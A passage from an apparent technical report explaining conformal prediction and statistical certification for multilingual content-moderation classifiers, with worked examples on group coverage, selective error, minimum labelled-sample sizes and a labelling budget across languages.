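Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. With the labels "violating" and "acceptable" and a target of 90% set coverage, it takes four steps:

1. The operator sets aside 999 labelled posts that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
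2. Each post gets a conformal score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the post's true label. A violating post that the classifier scored 0.8 gets 0.2, while an acceptable post that it scored 0.8 gets 0.8.
3. The operator sorts the conformal scores and takes the 900th smallest, because 900 is 90% of 999 + 1. This is the quantile. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new post, the system computes the conformal score of each label and keeps every label at or below 0.65. These labels form the prediction set.

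"Violating" stays in the set if the classifier's score is at least 0.35, and "acceptable" stays if it is at most 0.65. The system allows a post scored 0.2 because only "acceptable" stays in the set, and blocks a post scored 0.8 because only "violating" does. If the score is between 0.35 and 0.65, both labels stay and the classifier abstains.

If the new post comes from the same source as the calibration posts, its conformal score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the true label. The guarantee also holds for a poor classifier, but the abstention band is wider.

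When the classifier is very accurate, the quantile can fall below 0.5. With a quantile of 0.3, posts scored between 0.3 and 0.7 keep neither label. The operator can treat this empty set as an abstention, but it usually means the target is too loose. If only 2% of posts violate the policy, a model that labels every post acceptable already has 98% set coverage.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) shows that the coverage from one sample of *n* items typically differs from the target by about √(α(1 − α)/*n*), where α is the permitted error. With α = 10%, the difference is about three percentage points for 100 items and one point for 1,000.

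### One quantile for each group

Suppose 90% of posts are in English, with set coverage of 92%, and 10% are in Moroccan Arabic, with set coverage of 72%. The average is exactly 90%, so the guarantee holds, although the true label is missing from 28% of the Moroccan Arabic sets. The guarantee would still hold if set coverage were zero for Moroccan Arabic and 100% for English.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, looked for such hidden failures in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, which give a range of values instead of a set of labels. They examined 68 combinations of high-risk subgroup, forecasting model (two were used) and coverage target (90% or 95%). In 57 of these, coverage for the high-risk patients fell below the target under at least one of two standard methods, even though overall coverage was on target. The abstract attributes all 57 failures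 to using one band for everyone, but the detailed results show that this method fell short in only 44% of cases.

With a single band, coverage averaged 6.1 points below target for the groups at high clinical risk. Average coverage was on target for groups defined by sex, age, education or race, although it was about five points too low for people over 80. An operator who checked only the usual demographic groups could have missed most of the shortfall.

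The simplest fix is Mondrian conformal prediction, which repeats the procedure separately for each group. If the quantile is 0.60 for English and 0.85 for Moroccan Arabic, the classifier abstains on English posts scored from 0.40 to 0.60 and on Moroccan Arabic posts scored from 0.15 to 0.85. Each language then has at least 90% set coverage, although the classifier gives both labels to every post in a language with very few calibration posts.

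In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2020) proposed this as a standard of fairness called equalized coverage. The sets may differ in size between groups, and the difference shows users how much less certain the model's predictions are for one group. Romano and colleagues argue that the operator should collect more data when the sizes are unequal.

More calibration data alone would not have fixed the single band. Zhong, Wang and colleagues show that a quantile computed for everyone is too low for a group with more large errors than average, however many patients the calibration set contains, so such a group needs its own quantile.

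### Equal set coverage, unequal error

Equalized coverage still allows very different error rates among the posts that the classifier decides. With two labels and no empty sets, a set that contains both labels can't be wrong, so every failure falls on a decided post:

selective error = (1 − set coverage) / decision rate

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, with 90% set coverage in both, and 100 posts in each language get the wrong single label. If it abstains on 10% of posts in one language, it decides 900 and its selective error is 11%. If it abstains on 60% in the other, it decides 400 and its selective error is 25%.

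The second language has more than twice the selective error of the first and six times as many abstentions, yet the two satisfy equalized coverage perfectly. Set coverage is a poor target for moderation because it counts an undecided post as a success.

### Limiting misses and false alarms

Label-conditional conformal prediction limits each kind of error separately by computing one quantile from the violating posts and another from the acceptable ones. For example, an operator could require the classifier to allow at most 5% of violating posts in Moroccan Arabic and block at most 1% of acceptable ones.

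For the lower threshold, the operator takes 199 violating posts in Moroccan Arabic. The quantile is the 190th smallest conformal score (95% of 200), which belongs to the post with the tenth-lowest classifier score. If that classifier score is 0.12, the system allows only posts that score below 0.12. For the upper threshold, the operator takes 999 acceptable posts and finds the tenth-highest classifier score, say 0.93. The system blocks only posts that score above 0.93. It abstains on posts that score from 0.12 to 0.93.

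This produces the two thresholds that moderation needs. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the method as a special case of Mondrian prediction, where groups can depend on the item, its label or both. An operator can therefore set the same two limits in every language and let the thresholds differ.

Equal limits of this kind generally produce unequal overall set coverage. In the earlier two-language example, 11% of posts in language A and 26% in language B are violations. If set coverage is 95% for violating posts and 99% for acceptable ones in both languages, overall coverage is 98.6% in A and 98.0% in B. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023), which deals with predicting numbers, also finds the two kinds of equality generally incompatible. The limits on each label are more useful for moderation because they correspond to missed abuse and wrongful removal.

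They still don't limit the share of removals that are wrong. If 20 of 1,000 posts violate the policy, blocking 1% of the other 980 removes about ten acceptable posts. If the classifier is confident enough to block only eight of the 20 violating ones, more than half of its removals are mistakes.

### Limiting the selective error

Conformal risk control extends the conformal approach from set coverage to other kinds of loss. The standard version assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. But selective error, the error rate on the inputs a classifier does not abstain on, can rise as the classifier abstains more, as Jones and colleagues found for photos of blond men. An exact binomial test does not require this assumption.

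*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that, for independent items from one source, the number of errors among the decided items follows a binomial distribution at any fixed threshold. The operator can therefore calculate how unlikely it would be to see so few errors among the decided posts if the true selective error were above the limit.

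Suppose the operator has 500 labelled posts in Moroccan Arabic, and the classifier gets 60 of them wrong if it never abstains. The operator wants 95% confidence that selective error is within the 5% limit. In the first column, confidence means the probability the classifier assigns to its own verdict.

| Abstain below a confidence of | Posts decided | Errors | Observed selective error | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 5% |
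|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 420 | 23 | 5.5% | 72% |
| 0.80 | 360 | 11 | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 210 | 4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The Clopper–Pearson bound expresses the same test as an error rate. It is the highest true error rate at which the observed number of errors, or fewer, would still occur with a given probability. For six errors in 300 and a probability of 5%, the bound is 3.9%.

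That bound is valid if the operator planned to test only the 0.90 threshold. Testing four thresholds and keeping the best raises the chance that one passes by luck, so each has to pass at 1.25% instead of 5%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies a similar correction to a list of thresholds fixed in advance, and issues no certificate if none passes. Here only 0.90 passes, with a corrected bound of about 4.7%. The stricter 0.95 threshold has a slightly lower observed error but fails because 210 posts are too little evidence.

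Another approach, used in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026), is to choose the threshold on half of the data and test only that threshold on the other half. This removes the need for a correction but leaves fewer posts for the test. With three errors in 150 decided posts, the chance is 5.5%, and the threshold narrowly fails.

A limit on selective error also sets a minimum for abstention. Even a classifier that abstained only on its errors would have to abstain on a share of items equal to (error without abstention − limit) / (1 − limit). *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that no method can do better. The minimum is 7.4% for Moroccan Arabic, with 12% error, and would be 1.1% for English with 6% error. The threshold that passed abstains on 40%, mainly because many correct verdicts also have low confidence.

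The operator has to run the test separately for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that a single threshold exceeded the limit for at least one group in 47% of simulated trials when the mix of groups changed moderately. Separate thresholds don't depend on the mix, as long as the items within each group stay similar.

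Checking many groups also requires a correction. If the operator tests 20 languages at 95% confidence each, one may exceed the limit by chance. To be 95% sure about all ten languages in a set of ten, the operator can allow only a 0.5% chance of error per language. Testing four thresholds per language reduces this to 0.125% per threshold, and the 0.90 threshold no longer passes.

A limit on selective error can also be misleading when violations are rare. If 2% of posts violate the policy, a classifier that allows everything has a selective error of 2% and passes a 5% limit while missing every violation. The operator could test allowed and blocked posts separately to limit the share of each that is wrongly classified. But limiting the share of violating posts that get through still requires the label-conditional method, so it is the better starting point for most safety classifiers.

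### Posts that belong to several groups

A post can belong to several groups at once, such as when it is in Moroccan Arabic, mentions gay people and comes from a particular region. Mondrian prediction requires groups that don't overlap, so the operator would need a separate quantile for every combination, and most combinations have few labelled posts. A more cautious option is to use the highest quantile among the post's groups, but this can make the classifier abstain far more than necessary.

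*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead adjusts a common cut-off up or down for each group. Suppose the common cut-off on the conformal score is 0.55, Moroccan Arabic adds 0.20 and a mention of gay people adds 0.12. A post in Moroccan Arabic that mentions gay people then has a cut-off of 0.87, so the classifier abstains if the score it gives the post is between 0.13 and 0.87.

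Quantile regression finds these adjustments. For a 90% target, it penalises a cut-off that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. At the best fit, changing any one group's adjustment can't reduce the total penalty, so about 90% of each group's calibration posts are at or below their cut-offs. This holds for all groups at once, even when they share posts.

To make the guarantee exact, Gibbs and colleagues redo the fit for each new item, with that item included. Set coverage in each group is then at least 90%. It exceeds 90% by at most the number of groups divided by the expected number of calibration items in that group, so with 20 groups and an expected 400 calibration posts in one of them, that group's coverage is between 90% and 95%. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage.

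Fitting once and reusing the result takes much less computation for a classifier that screens every message. Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that the coverage of the prediction sets could fall well below the target with this approach, even with fairly large samples. Duchi proves that the shortfall shrinks at close to the fastest possible rate as data grow, but it may still be large at the sample size an operator has.

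These methods define groups by the item alone. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) also uses a single fit, but lets a group depend on the label as well as the item, as in "toxic comments that mention Muslims". It also lets a comment belong to a group with some probability, which helps when membership is unknown.

They tested the method on CivilComments, a collection of online comments used in several studies of abstention. After training DistilBERT on 269,038 comments, they split another 178,962 between calibration and testing in 100 different ways. Each of the 16 overlapping groups paired one of eight identities with one of two labels, toxic or non-toxic. For each method, they measured how far set coverage was from the target, averaged over the groups.

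| Calibration comments per group, on average | Result |
|---|---|
| 250 | One quantile per label came closest to the target |
| More than 500 | Kandinsky came closest, and improved with more data |

The method that sets one quantile per label did not improve with more data, because it does not use the identities. In a test with an average of 4,000 calibration comments per group, Kandinsky did best for groups with more than 2,000. The researchers did not report selective error, so an operator would still have to measure it.

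The version tested on comments uses only the classifier's output and the possible label. Two comments with the same score therefore get the same treatment whatever identities they mention, apart from some random tie-breaking. The operator needs group labels for the calibration data but not for live posts. This might suit African American English, because volunteers could supply labelled posts even though the system in the earlier table can't recognise the dialect. In practice, however, the operator has to estimate the probabilities of group membership, which the theory assumes are known.

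Guaranteeing coverage for each of two overlapping groups does not guarantee it for posts that belong to both. Zhong, Wang and colleagues found that a single band with a 90% target covered only 64% of cases among patients who had both a genetic risk factor and severe symptoms. Calibrating on everyone with the genetic risk factor raised this only to 73%. An operator who wants a guarantee for Moroccan Arabic posts that mention gay people therefore has to list that combination as its own group.

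### Why no method can guarantee every post

Ideally, the guarantee would go beyond longer lists of groups and hold for each individual post. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if each particular input has zero probability of appearing in the calibration data, only nearly useless prediction sets can provide this guarantee.

If a post never appears in the calibration data, those data would look the same whichever label is true for it. A method that guarantees 90% set coverage for this post under either label must include each label, "violating" and "acceptable", at least 90% of the time. It must therefore include both at least 80% of the time, which means abstaining on at least 80% of posts.

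The result applies almost unchanged to text, even though text is not strictly continuous, because most posts are new. The exceptions are texts that people copy thousands of times, which can have their own calibration data. For everything else, the operator has to choose groups that appear often in the calibration set.

### What protection costs

Guarantees for more groups usually require larger prediction sets. With two labels and no empty sets, an average of 1.2 labels per set means the classifier abstains on 20% of items.

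*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, each set to a 90% coverage target. The table shows two of the tests, an artificial one with six diagnoses and one on nursery school admissions with four priority ranks. The gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between a group's set coverage and 90%.

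| Method | Diagnoses: labels per set | Gap | Admissions: labels per set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 2.31 | 14.5 | 2.17 | 20.4 |
| Protect one attribute at a time | 2.42 | 6.2 | 1.85 | 12.1 |
| Protect every combination | 3.34 | 6.0 | 2.85 | 15.5 |
| Learned grouping | 2.23 | 4.2 | 1.09 | 11.8 |

Protecting every combination of attributes gave the largest prediction sets in both tests. On the diagnoses, it barely reduced the coverage gap compared with protecting one attribute at a time. Part of that gap doesn't harm accuracy, because the measure also counts coverage above the target, and overall coverage was 96%. On the admissions data, however, a group can exceed the 90% target by at most ten points, so an average gap of 15.5 points means that some groups were far below it.

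The learned grouping in the last row, the team's own method, finds items with similar patterns of error and lets them share calibration data, without using sensitive attributes as inputs. It produced small sets and the smallest gaps, but it strictly guarantees coverage only on average. A group's set coverage can fall short by up to the difference between its adjusted conformal scores and everyone else's, and the operator can't know that difference without labelled data from the group. The tests used tabular data and medical images, so the method is unproven on text.

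The drawbacks can also fall mainly on the groups that need protection. When Zhong, Wang and colleagues repaired their Alzheimer's forecasts, the typical high-risk subgroup got a band 1.2 times as wide as the single band. With a 90% target, the band for patients with severe symptoms was 2.1 times as wide. In moderation, a wider band corresponds to more abstention, so if the fallback blocks posts by default, a group that gains accuracy may also have more of its posts blocked.

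### What breaks in practice

Conformal methods can only place a threshold between scores that the classifier actually gives. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that separate phishing and spam from legitimate email. BERT, trained for the task, gave 1,176 different scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, general-purpose models asked only for a probability, gave 11 and 10.

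The team set a 1% limit on false positives and calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails. They compared this with the usual method of choosing a threshold on validation data.

| Model | False positives: ordinary / conformal | Harmful or unwanted emails caught: ordinary / conformal |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% / 0.6% | 99.6% / 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% / 0.8% | 93.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% / 0.1% | 88.7% / 56.4% |

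GPT-4o gave so many emails the same score that a large block of them had to fall on the same side of the threshold. Keeping the whole block below the threshold satisfied the limit but missed nearly half of the unwanted email. Temperature scaling didn't help, because it can't separate emails with identical scores.

Averaging three runs of GPT-4o, with some randomness in its answers, produced 105 different scores and caught 73.2% of unwanted email with 0.5% false positives, but it tripled the number of model calls. Random tie-breaking caught 80%, but 17% of the decisions depended on a random draw, which would be hard to defend to someone whose post was removed. Both models are now old, so an operator should count the different scores its own model gives in each language before choosing a target.

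The guarantee applies to the posts the system assigns to a group, and errors in identifying groups mean these may not be the posts the operator had in mind. In the earlier example, a third of the messages under the Norwegian thresholds were in English. If set coverage is 90% for all these messages and 98% for the English ones, it is only 86% for the Norwegian ones. Calibrating on correctly identified Norwegian doesn't solve this, because the identifier still sends some Norwegian messages to other thresholds. The calibration posts have to pass through the same identifier as live posts.

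The most serious weakness is that calibration data can differ from live traffic. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on those from another collection, false positives reached 2.1%, twice the limit. With the collections swapped, GPT-4o reached 1.7%, while Claude stayed within the limit both ways. Bista and colleagues also point out that confirmed legitimate emails are not a random sample, because each has passed through an earlier filter or review.

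The same problem arises when an operator calibrates a safety classifier on translated sentences, user reports or the posts that reviewers happened to see. A label-conditional limit on false positives requires a random sample of acceptable live posts in the relevant language, and a limit on misses requires violating posts, including ones nobody reported. The operator also has to rescore the calibration set and recompute the thresholds after every change to the model or its prompt.

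## What to do when a group has too little labelled data

The earlier table of error rates included 60 Luganda items, only 20 of them violating. With so few, the operator can't tell whether the classifier misses 22% of violations in Luganda or 61%. Such a group is under-validated, meaning it has too few labelled examples to show how well the classifier works on it, even if the classifier is excellent.

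### How few labels are too few

To limit errors to a share α, conformal prediction needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples, as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) states. A 5% limit therefore requires at least 19. With only 18, the threshold would be the 19th-smallest conformal score, which doesn't exist, so the method keeps every label for every post and abstains on all of them. To limit misses separately to 5%, an operator needs at least 19 violating posts. Limiting false positives to 1% requires at least 99 acceptable posts.

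Nineteen violating posts are enough to set a threshold, but an unreliable one. The system allows only posts that score below the lowest-scoring of the 19. This keeps the miss rate to 5% on average, but the true miss rate is above 5% in 38% of possible samples and above 10% in 14%.

To be 95% sure that the miss rate is below 5%, the operator needs 59 violating posts, all scoring at or above the threshold. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no miss among 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. The lowest-scoring post sets this threshold, so one mislabelled joke with a very low score could make the abstention band much wider. With 234 violating posts, the operator can disregard the six lowest scores and use the seventh as the threshold, with the same confidence.

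If 1% of posts break the policy, finding 59 violating ones takes about 5,900 randomly chosen posts, and the real share can be much lower. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. At those rates, finding 59 examples takes about 20,000 randomly chosen tweets for hate speech and 236,000 for violent hate speech.

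The share of hate speech also varies by country. Using a definition that included attacks on political groups, *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found hate speech in 1.7% of tweets from India and 0.2% of those from Kenya. At these rates, finding 59 examples would take about 3,500 random tweets from India and 29,500 from Kenya.

Labelling high-scoring posts first finds hateful posts much faster. In the 2026 data, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Roughly one tweet in 22 was hateful in that group, compared with one in 670 below it. To measure misses, though, the operator still has to sample from both groups and weight each by its share of traffic, so the simple count of 59 no longer applies. On Nigerian Twitter, *NaijaHate* (2024) found that reviewing the 1% of tweets most likely to be hateful would catch 60% of the hate speech, but catching 76% would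 require reviewing 10% of all tweets.

Guaranteeing a limit on selective error, the error rate on the examples a classifier decides, also requires a minimum number of labelled examples. To be 95% sure that a group's selective error is below 10%, the operator needs at least 29 labelled examples that the classifier decided, all correctly. If 50 groups equally share the 5% chance of a false guarantee, each group gets 0.1% and needs at least 66 such examples.

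### Guarantees that the data can't deliver

Those minimums assume that the classifier makes no errors on the labelled sample. If its true selective error is 5%, well within the 10% limit, it has only a 23% chance of making 29 correct decisions in a row, so the operator would fail to certify it about three times out of four.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, separate these two problems. Validity means that a certificate, once granted, is trustworthy. Availability is the chance that the data will yield a certificate at all. For *n* decided examples and a true error rate *r*, it is

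availability = P(Bin(*n*, *r*) ≤ *e*\*)

where Bin(*n*, *r*) is the random number of errors and *e*\* is the largest number that still passes the Clopper–Pearson test. An operator can therefore work out before buying any labels whether they are likely to be enough.

The following figures are for a limit of 10%, a true error of 5%, an overall confidence of 95%, and an 80% chance that any one group gets its certificate.

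| Groups | Decided examples needed per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

The number of labelled examples needed per group rises slowly as groups are added, but it rises much faster as the true error approaches the limit. With 50 groups and a 10% limit, each group needs 450 examples if the true error is 5% and 13,407 if it is 9%, because distinguishing 9% from 10% takes much more data. A language with few labels often has a weaker classifier too, so it needs more labelled examples than English but has fewer. Stricter confidence thresholds can lower the error, but the classifier then decides fewer posts, which leaves fewer examples for measuring that error.

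Merging small groups gives each certificate more data. Priye and colleagues compared ways of choosing which groups to merge against a baseline that merged groups until each unit had a similar number of labels. A planner given the true error rates could certify 15.7 percentage points more of the traffic than the baseline. A planner that estimated the error rates from a limited sample gained only 0.5 points, because it favoured groups that had looked good by chance. Choosing between candidate groupings on separate data gained 6.0 points, only about two points more than the average random grouping.

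A certificate for a merged unit covers only the unit's average. If the operator merges Luganda with Danish because their error rates look similar, the guarantee doesn't apply to either language on its own. In a test on requests to a conversational assistant sorted into 18 scenarios, forbidding merges across scenarios cut the certified share of traffic by 17 to 25 points. Even then, no method certified anything in more than six scenarios on average. Priye and colleagues still recommend keeping named, legally defined or fairness-sensitive groups separate, or deciding in advance which merges are acceptable.

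A less drastic option is to divide the permitted chance of a false guarantee unequally among groups. The overall guarantee still holds as long as the shares add up to the same total and the operator fixes them before seeing the certification data. In simulations, giving larger shares to groups that were close to passing raised the proportion of traffic certified by 1.1 percentage points on average. However, this favours those groups and may leave the worst-served language with nothing.

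The moderation test used CivilComments and a simple word-based classifier. It grouped comments by which of five kinds of violation the classifier predicted, not by language. When at most 10% of blocks could be wrong, the method certified 97% of the proposed blocks if it treated them as one group and 85% if it treated each kind of violation separately.

That result is too optimistic for most platforms, because 48% of the comments in the pool were toxic. If a classifier flags 60% of violating posts and 5% of acceptable ones, 92% of its blocks would be correct in that pool, but only 11% would be correct on a platform where 1% of posts violate the policy. The test also certified only blocks, so it provides no evidence about missed violations.

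A certificate can also stop being valid without anyone noticing when the mix of requests changes. In another set of requests to an assistant, Priye and colleagues raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, and precision fell to 75%, against a target of 90%. Reweighting the old labels to match the new mix restored precision, but the system then decided only 46% of requests.

Reweighting can't help when the requests look the same but the right answers change, as when a harmless word becomes a slur. In one experiment, researchers turned 5% of confident correct answers into errors. New labels restored precision, but the system made decisions about half as often. When the researchers changed 10%, it abstained on everything. Monitoring detected a smaller change, of 2.5%, within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

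### Falling back on a parent group

Instead of merging small groups, an operator can keep them separate and give each a larger group to fall back on. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* proposes such a method, HG-CRC. For languages, the hierarchy might run from Moroccan Arabic to Arabic, then to the Semitic languages and finally to all traffic. The method takes four steps:

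1. Drop every group with fewer than 30 labelled examples, and divide the permitted chance of a false guarantee equally among the rest.
2. Starting with the smallest groups, find the loosest confidence threshold at which each one passes the test for selective error. A group with no such threshold stays uncertified.
3. Set each parent's threshold using only the examples that its certified subgroups left undecided. These tend to be harder, so a threshold based on all the parent's examples would be too loose.
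4. Send each new item to its most specific certified group. If the classifier's confidence is too low there, try the parent, and so on upwards. Abstain if no level accepts the item.

The fallback assumes that the parent group's threshold also suits the smaller group. Suppose a classifier using the Arabic threshold decides 300 labelled posts and gets 15 wrong. Its error rate is 5%, well within a 10% limit. But if 20 of those posts are in Moroccan Arabic and six of them are wrong, the error rate in that dialect is 30%. HG-CRC does not test the dialect separately because the dialect has fewer than 30 examples.

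The operator should look at those 20 posts anyway, because a sample too small to prove that a borrowed threshold is safe can still show that it is unsafe. If the true error rate were 10%, six or more errors in 20 would occur only about 1% of the time, so finding six would suggest that the true rate is higher.

The researchers tested HG-CRC on multiple-choice exam questions grouped by difficulty, and nobody has yet shown how it performs on moderation or across languages. They set a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. This shift pushed the error rate over the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, as mentioned earlier, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B.

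Separate thresholds without the hierarchy already reduced those figures to 0%, 0% and 11%. The hierarchy adds a guarantee for all certified groups at once and a fallback for small ones. When difficulty did not shift, HG-CRC also eliminated violations for Qwen and Llama, but the decision rate fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama.

Most of that safety came from abstaining more. A single threshold, tightened until it decided as few questions as HG-CRC, protected the worst-served group about equally well in five of six comparisons. But an operator wouldn't know in advance how far to tighten the threshold, whereas HG-CRC finds a level automatically. HG-CRC can't make up for a weak classifier. On a harder exam, where Qwen and Gemma got more than half of the questions wrong, both abstained on every question.

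A hierarchy based on language families may not match how a classifier behaves, since two related languages can have different scripts and amounts of training data. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) instead pools classes whose conformal scores have similar distributions. Pooling usually brought each class closer to its coverage target on four image datasets with up to 1,000 classes. An operator could pool languages in the same way, but needs some labels in each to see which ones are similar, and with only five labelled posts in Luganda, any similarity could be due to chance.

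Another approach treats each language as one draw from a population of languages. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that an earlier version of this method is overcautious when there are few reference groups, because it adds (1 − α)/*K* to its target of 1 − α, where *K* is the number of those groups. For a 5% error limit, the raised target stays at or below 100% only if *K* is at least 19, so the minimum of 19 examples becomes a minimum of 19 languages. The earlier method also assumes that the new language resembles a random draw from the same population, which is doubtful for a language that stands out because it has so little data. The generalised method also uses a few initial observations from the new group.

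### Borrowing a threshold or buying labels

The most cautious option is to abstain on every item in the group until there is enough evidence. This avoids automatic errors, but if the fallback is to block, the platform blocks every item in the group.

Borrowing a threshold costs nothing, but it can fail in either direction. The HG-CRC researchers also tried carrying a threshold over from a broad, difficult exam to an easier science exam. These are the decision rates for Llama when they used labels only from the new exam or pooled them with those from the old one:

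| Labels from the new exam | New labels only | Old and new labels pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 29% |
| 25 | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 56% | 36% |
| 250 | 68% | 39% |
| 500 | 70% | 42% |

With up to about 50 new labels, adding labels from the old exam worked better than using the new ones alone. By 100, the new labels worked much better alone, because the old exam's labels kept the pooled threshold too strict. With the borrowed threshold, Qwen and Gemma abstained on every question. A threshold that is too loose is more dangerous. When a threshold set on easy questions was used on hard ones, Qwen was wrong on 23% of the questions it answered, against a limit of 10%.

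In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) derived a harmfulness score from three chatbot models' internal activity on prompts in ten widely used languages. The score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, but harmful prompts scored lower than in the widely used languages. A threshold set on the widely used languages would therefore miss more harmful prompts in these six, which suggests that a borrowed threshold is likely to fail the same way in moderation.

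One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language often improved the F1 score. Labels in one of the six languages also helped with the others, though how much depended on the model. Gemma's average F1 was 91 both in the language that supplied the labels and in the other five, while Llama's was 80 in the language that supplied them and 63 in the others.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They measured how strongly the internal signal that accompanies harmful English prompts appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language they reported, the signal was below 10% of its English strength, and in several it was negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

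The two findings are partly compatible, because a weak signal can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues also learned their signal from ten languages instead of English alone. Neither study tested a standalone safety classifier, but both give some reason not to trust an English threshold without examples from the target language.

A handful of labels may therefore be enough to place a useful threshold, but it can't prove that the threshold is safe. An operator can use the threshold provisionally while people check a large random sample of the classifier's decisions. Suppose a language has 1,000 posts a day and the classifier decides 800 of them. Checking a quarter of those gives 200 examples on the first day, enough for a good chance of certifying a selective error below 10%. But if ten posts a day violate the policy, finding 59 violations takes six days even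 if people check every post. A small language will have few blocks, so until then reviewers can confirm each one before it takes effect. The operator must fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes a false guarantee more likely.

Buying labels helps only if they are accurate. In the HG-CRC experiments, flipping 5% of the calibration labels at random cut the decision rate from 85% to 57%, and flipping 10% cut it to 8.5%. Selective error stayed within the limit because the wrong labels made the classifier look less accurate than it was. Mislabelling that matches the classifier's own mistakes would make it look more accurate than it was. Even trained annotators often disagree about hate speech. In the study of 540,000 tweets, agreement ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so three people labelled each tweet.

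### Improving the classifier without local labels

Training data from other languages can make the classifier itself more accurate, which leaves more room between its error rate and the limit. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built a safety classifier for 100 languages using training data in only 13. To choose the 13, they translated a set of prompts into all 100 languages, ran the translations through XLM-R, a language model trained on text in those languages, and grouped the languages into eight clusters by how similarly the model represented them. They then picked one or two widely used languages from each cluster, translated about 30,000 labelled examples into them, and trained the classifier on the result.

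In the 11 other languages tested in detail, including Hausa, Sinhala and Icelandic, the larger version's F1, averaged over six benchmarks, ranged from 82.6 to 86.3, compared with 86.3 in English. The smaller version's F1 ranged from 77.7 to 85.7, compared with 83.7 in English.

For some languages, training on another language worked about as well as training on the language itself. A model trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi model scored 86.1, compared with 85.6 for one trained on Sindhi. The choice of training language mattered. Across six Indian languages, a model trained on Hindi scored 86.3, one trained on Chinese scored 82.7, and one trained on both scored 87.6.

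Both these tests and the training used machine translations of English benchmarks, so the model has learned to recognise threats that an English speaker might make, in the wording a translation system would choose. The larger version scored only 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark with native examples of culturally specific harm. But both scored above 80 on IndicSafe, another native benchmark.

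Hate speech detectors do even worse on real traffic. *HateDay* found that their average precision, a measure of how well they rank hateful posts above the rest, was 40% on academic datasets but 9.4% on random tweets. Much of that gap arises because hate speech is rarer in real traffic than in most benchmarks.

Bansal and Mishra report F1 but not calibration or the effect of thresholds. An operator who adopts CREST for Luganda might get a better classifier but would still have too little labelled data to validate it. Transfer reduces the number of labels needed for training, but the number needed to guarantee that the error rate is below a set limit depends on that rate and that limit.

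### A labelling budget for three languages

Suppose an operator has $9,000 to validate a classifier in Indonesian, Swahili and Luganda, and 1% of posts in each language violate the policy. Three people label every post, and each labels 100 posts an hour for $10 an hour. Each labelled post therefore costs $0.30, and the budget covers 30,000 posts in total. Tonneau and colleagues paid their annotators between $5 and $24 an hour, and assumed 100 tweets an hour when they estimated the cost of moderation.

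The operator wants to miss at most 5% of violating posts and block at most 1% of acceptable ones in each language, with 95% confidence that all six limits hold. If the operator splits the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the limits, each language needs 94 violating posts. But acceptable posts are plentiful, so the operator can allot 1.5 percentage points of that 5% to each miss limit and about 0.17 to each false-positive limit. Each language then needs 82 violating posts and 637 acceptable ones. A random sample of 10,000 posts should contain about 100 violating posts, which will very probably be enough.

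| | Indonesian | Swahili | Luganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts per month | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 6,000 |
| Labels if shared out by traffic | 28,555 | 1,428 | 17 |
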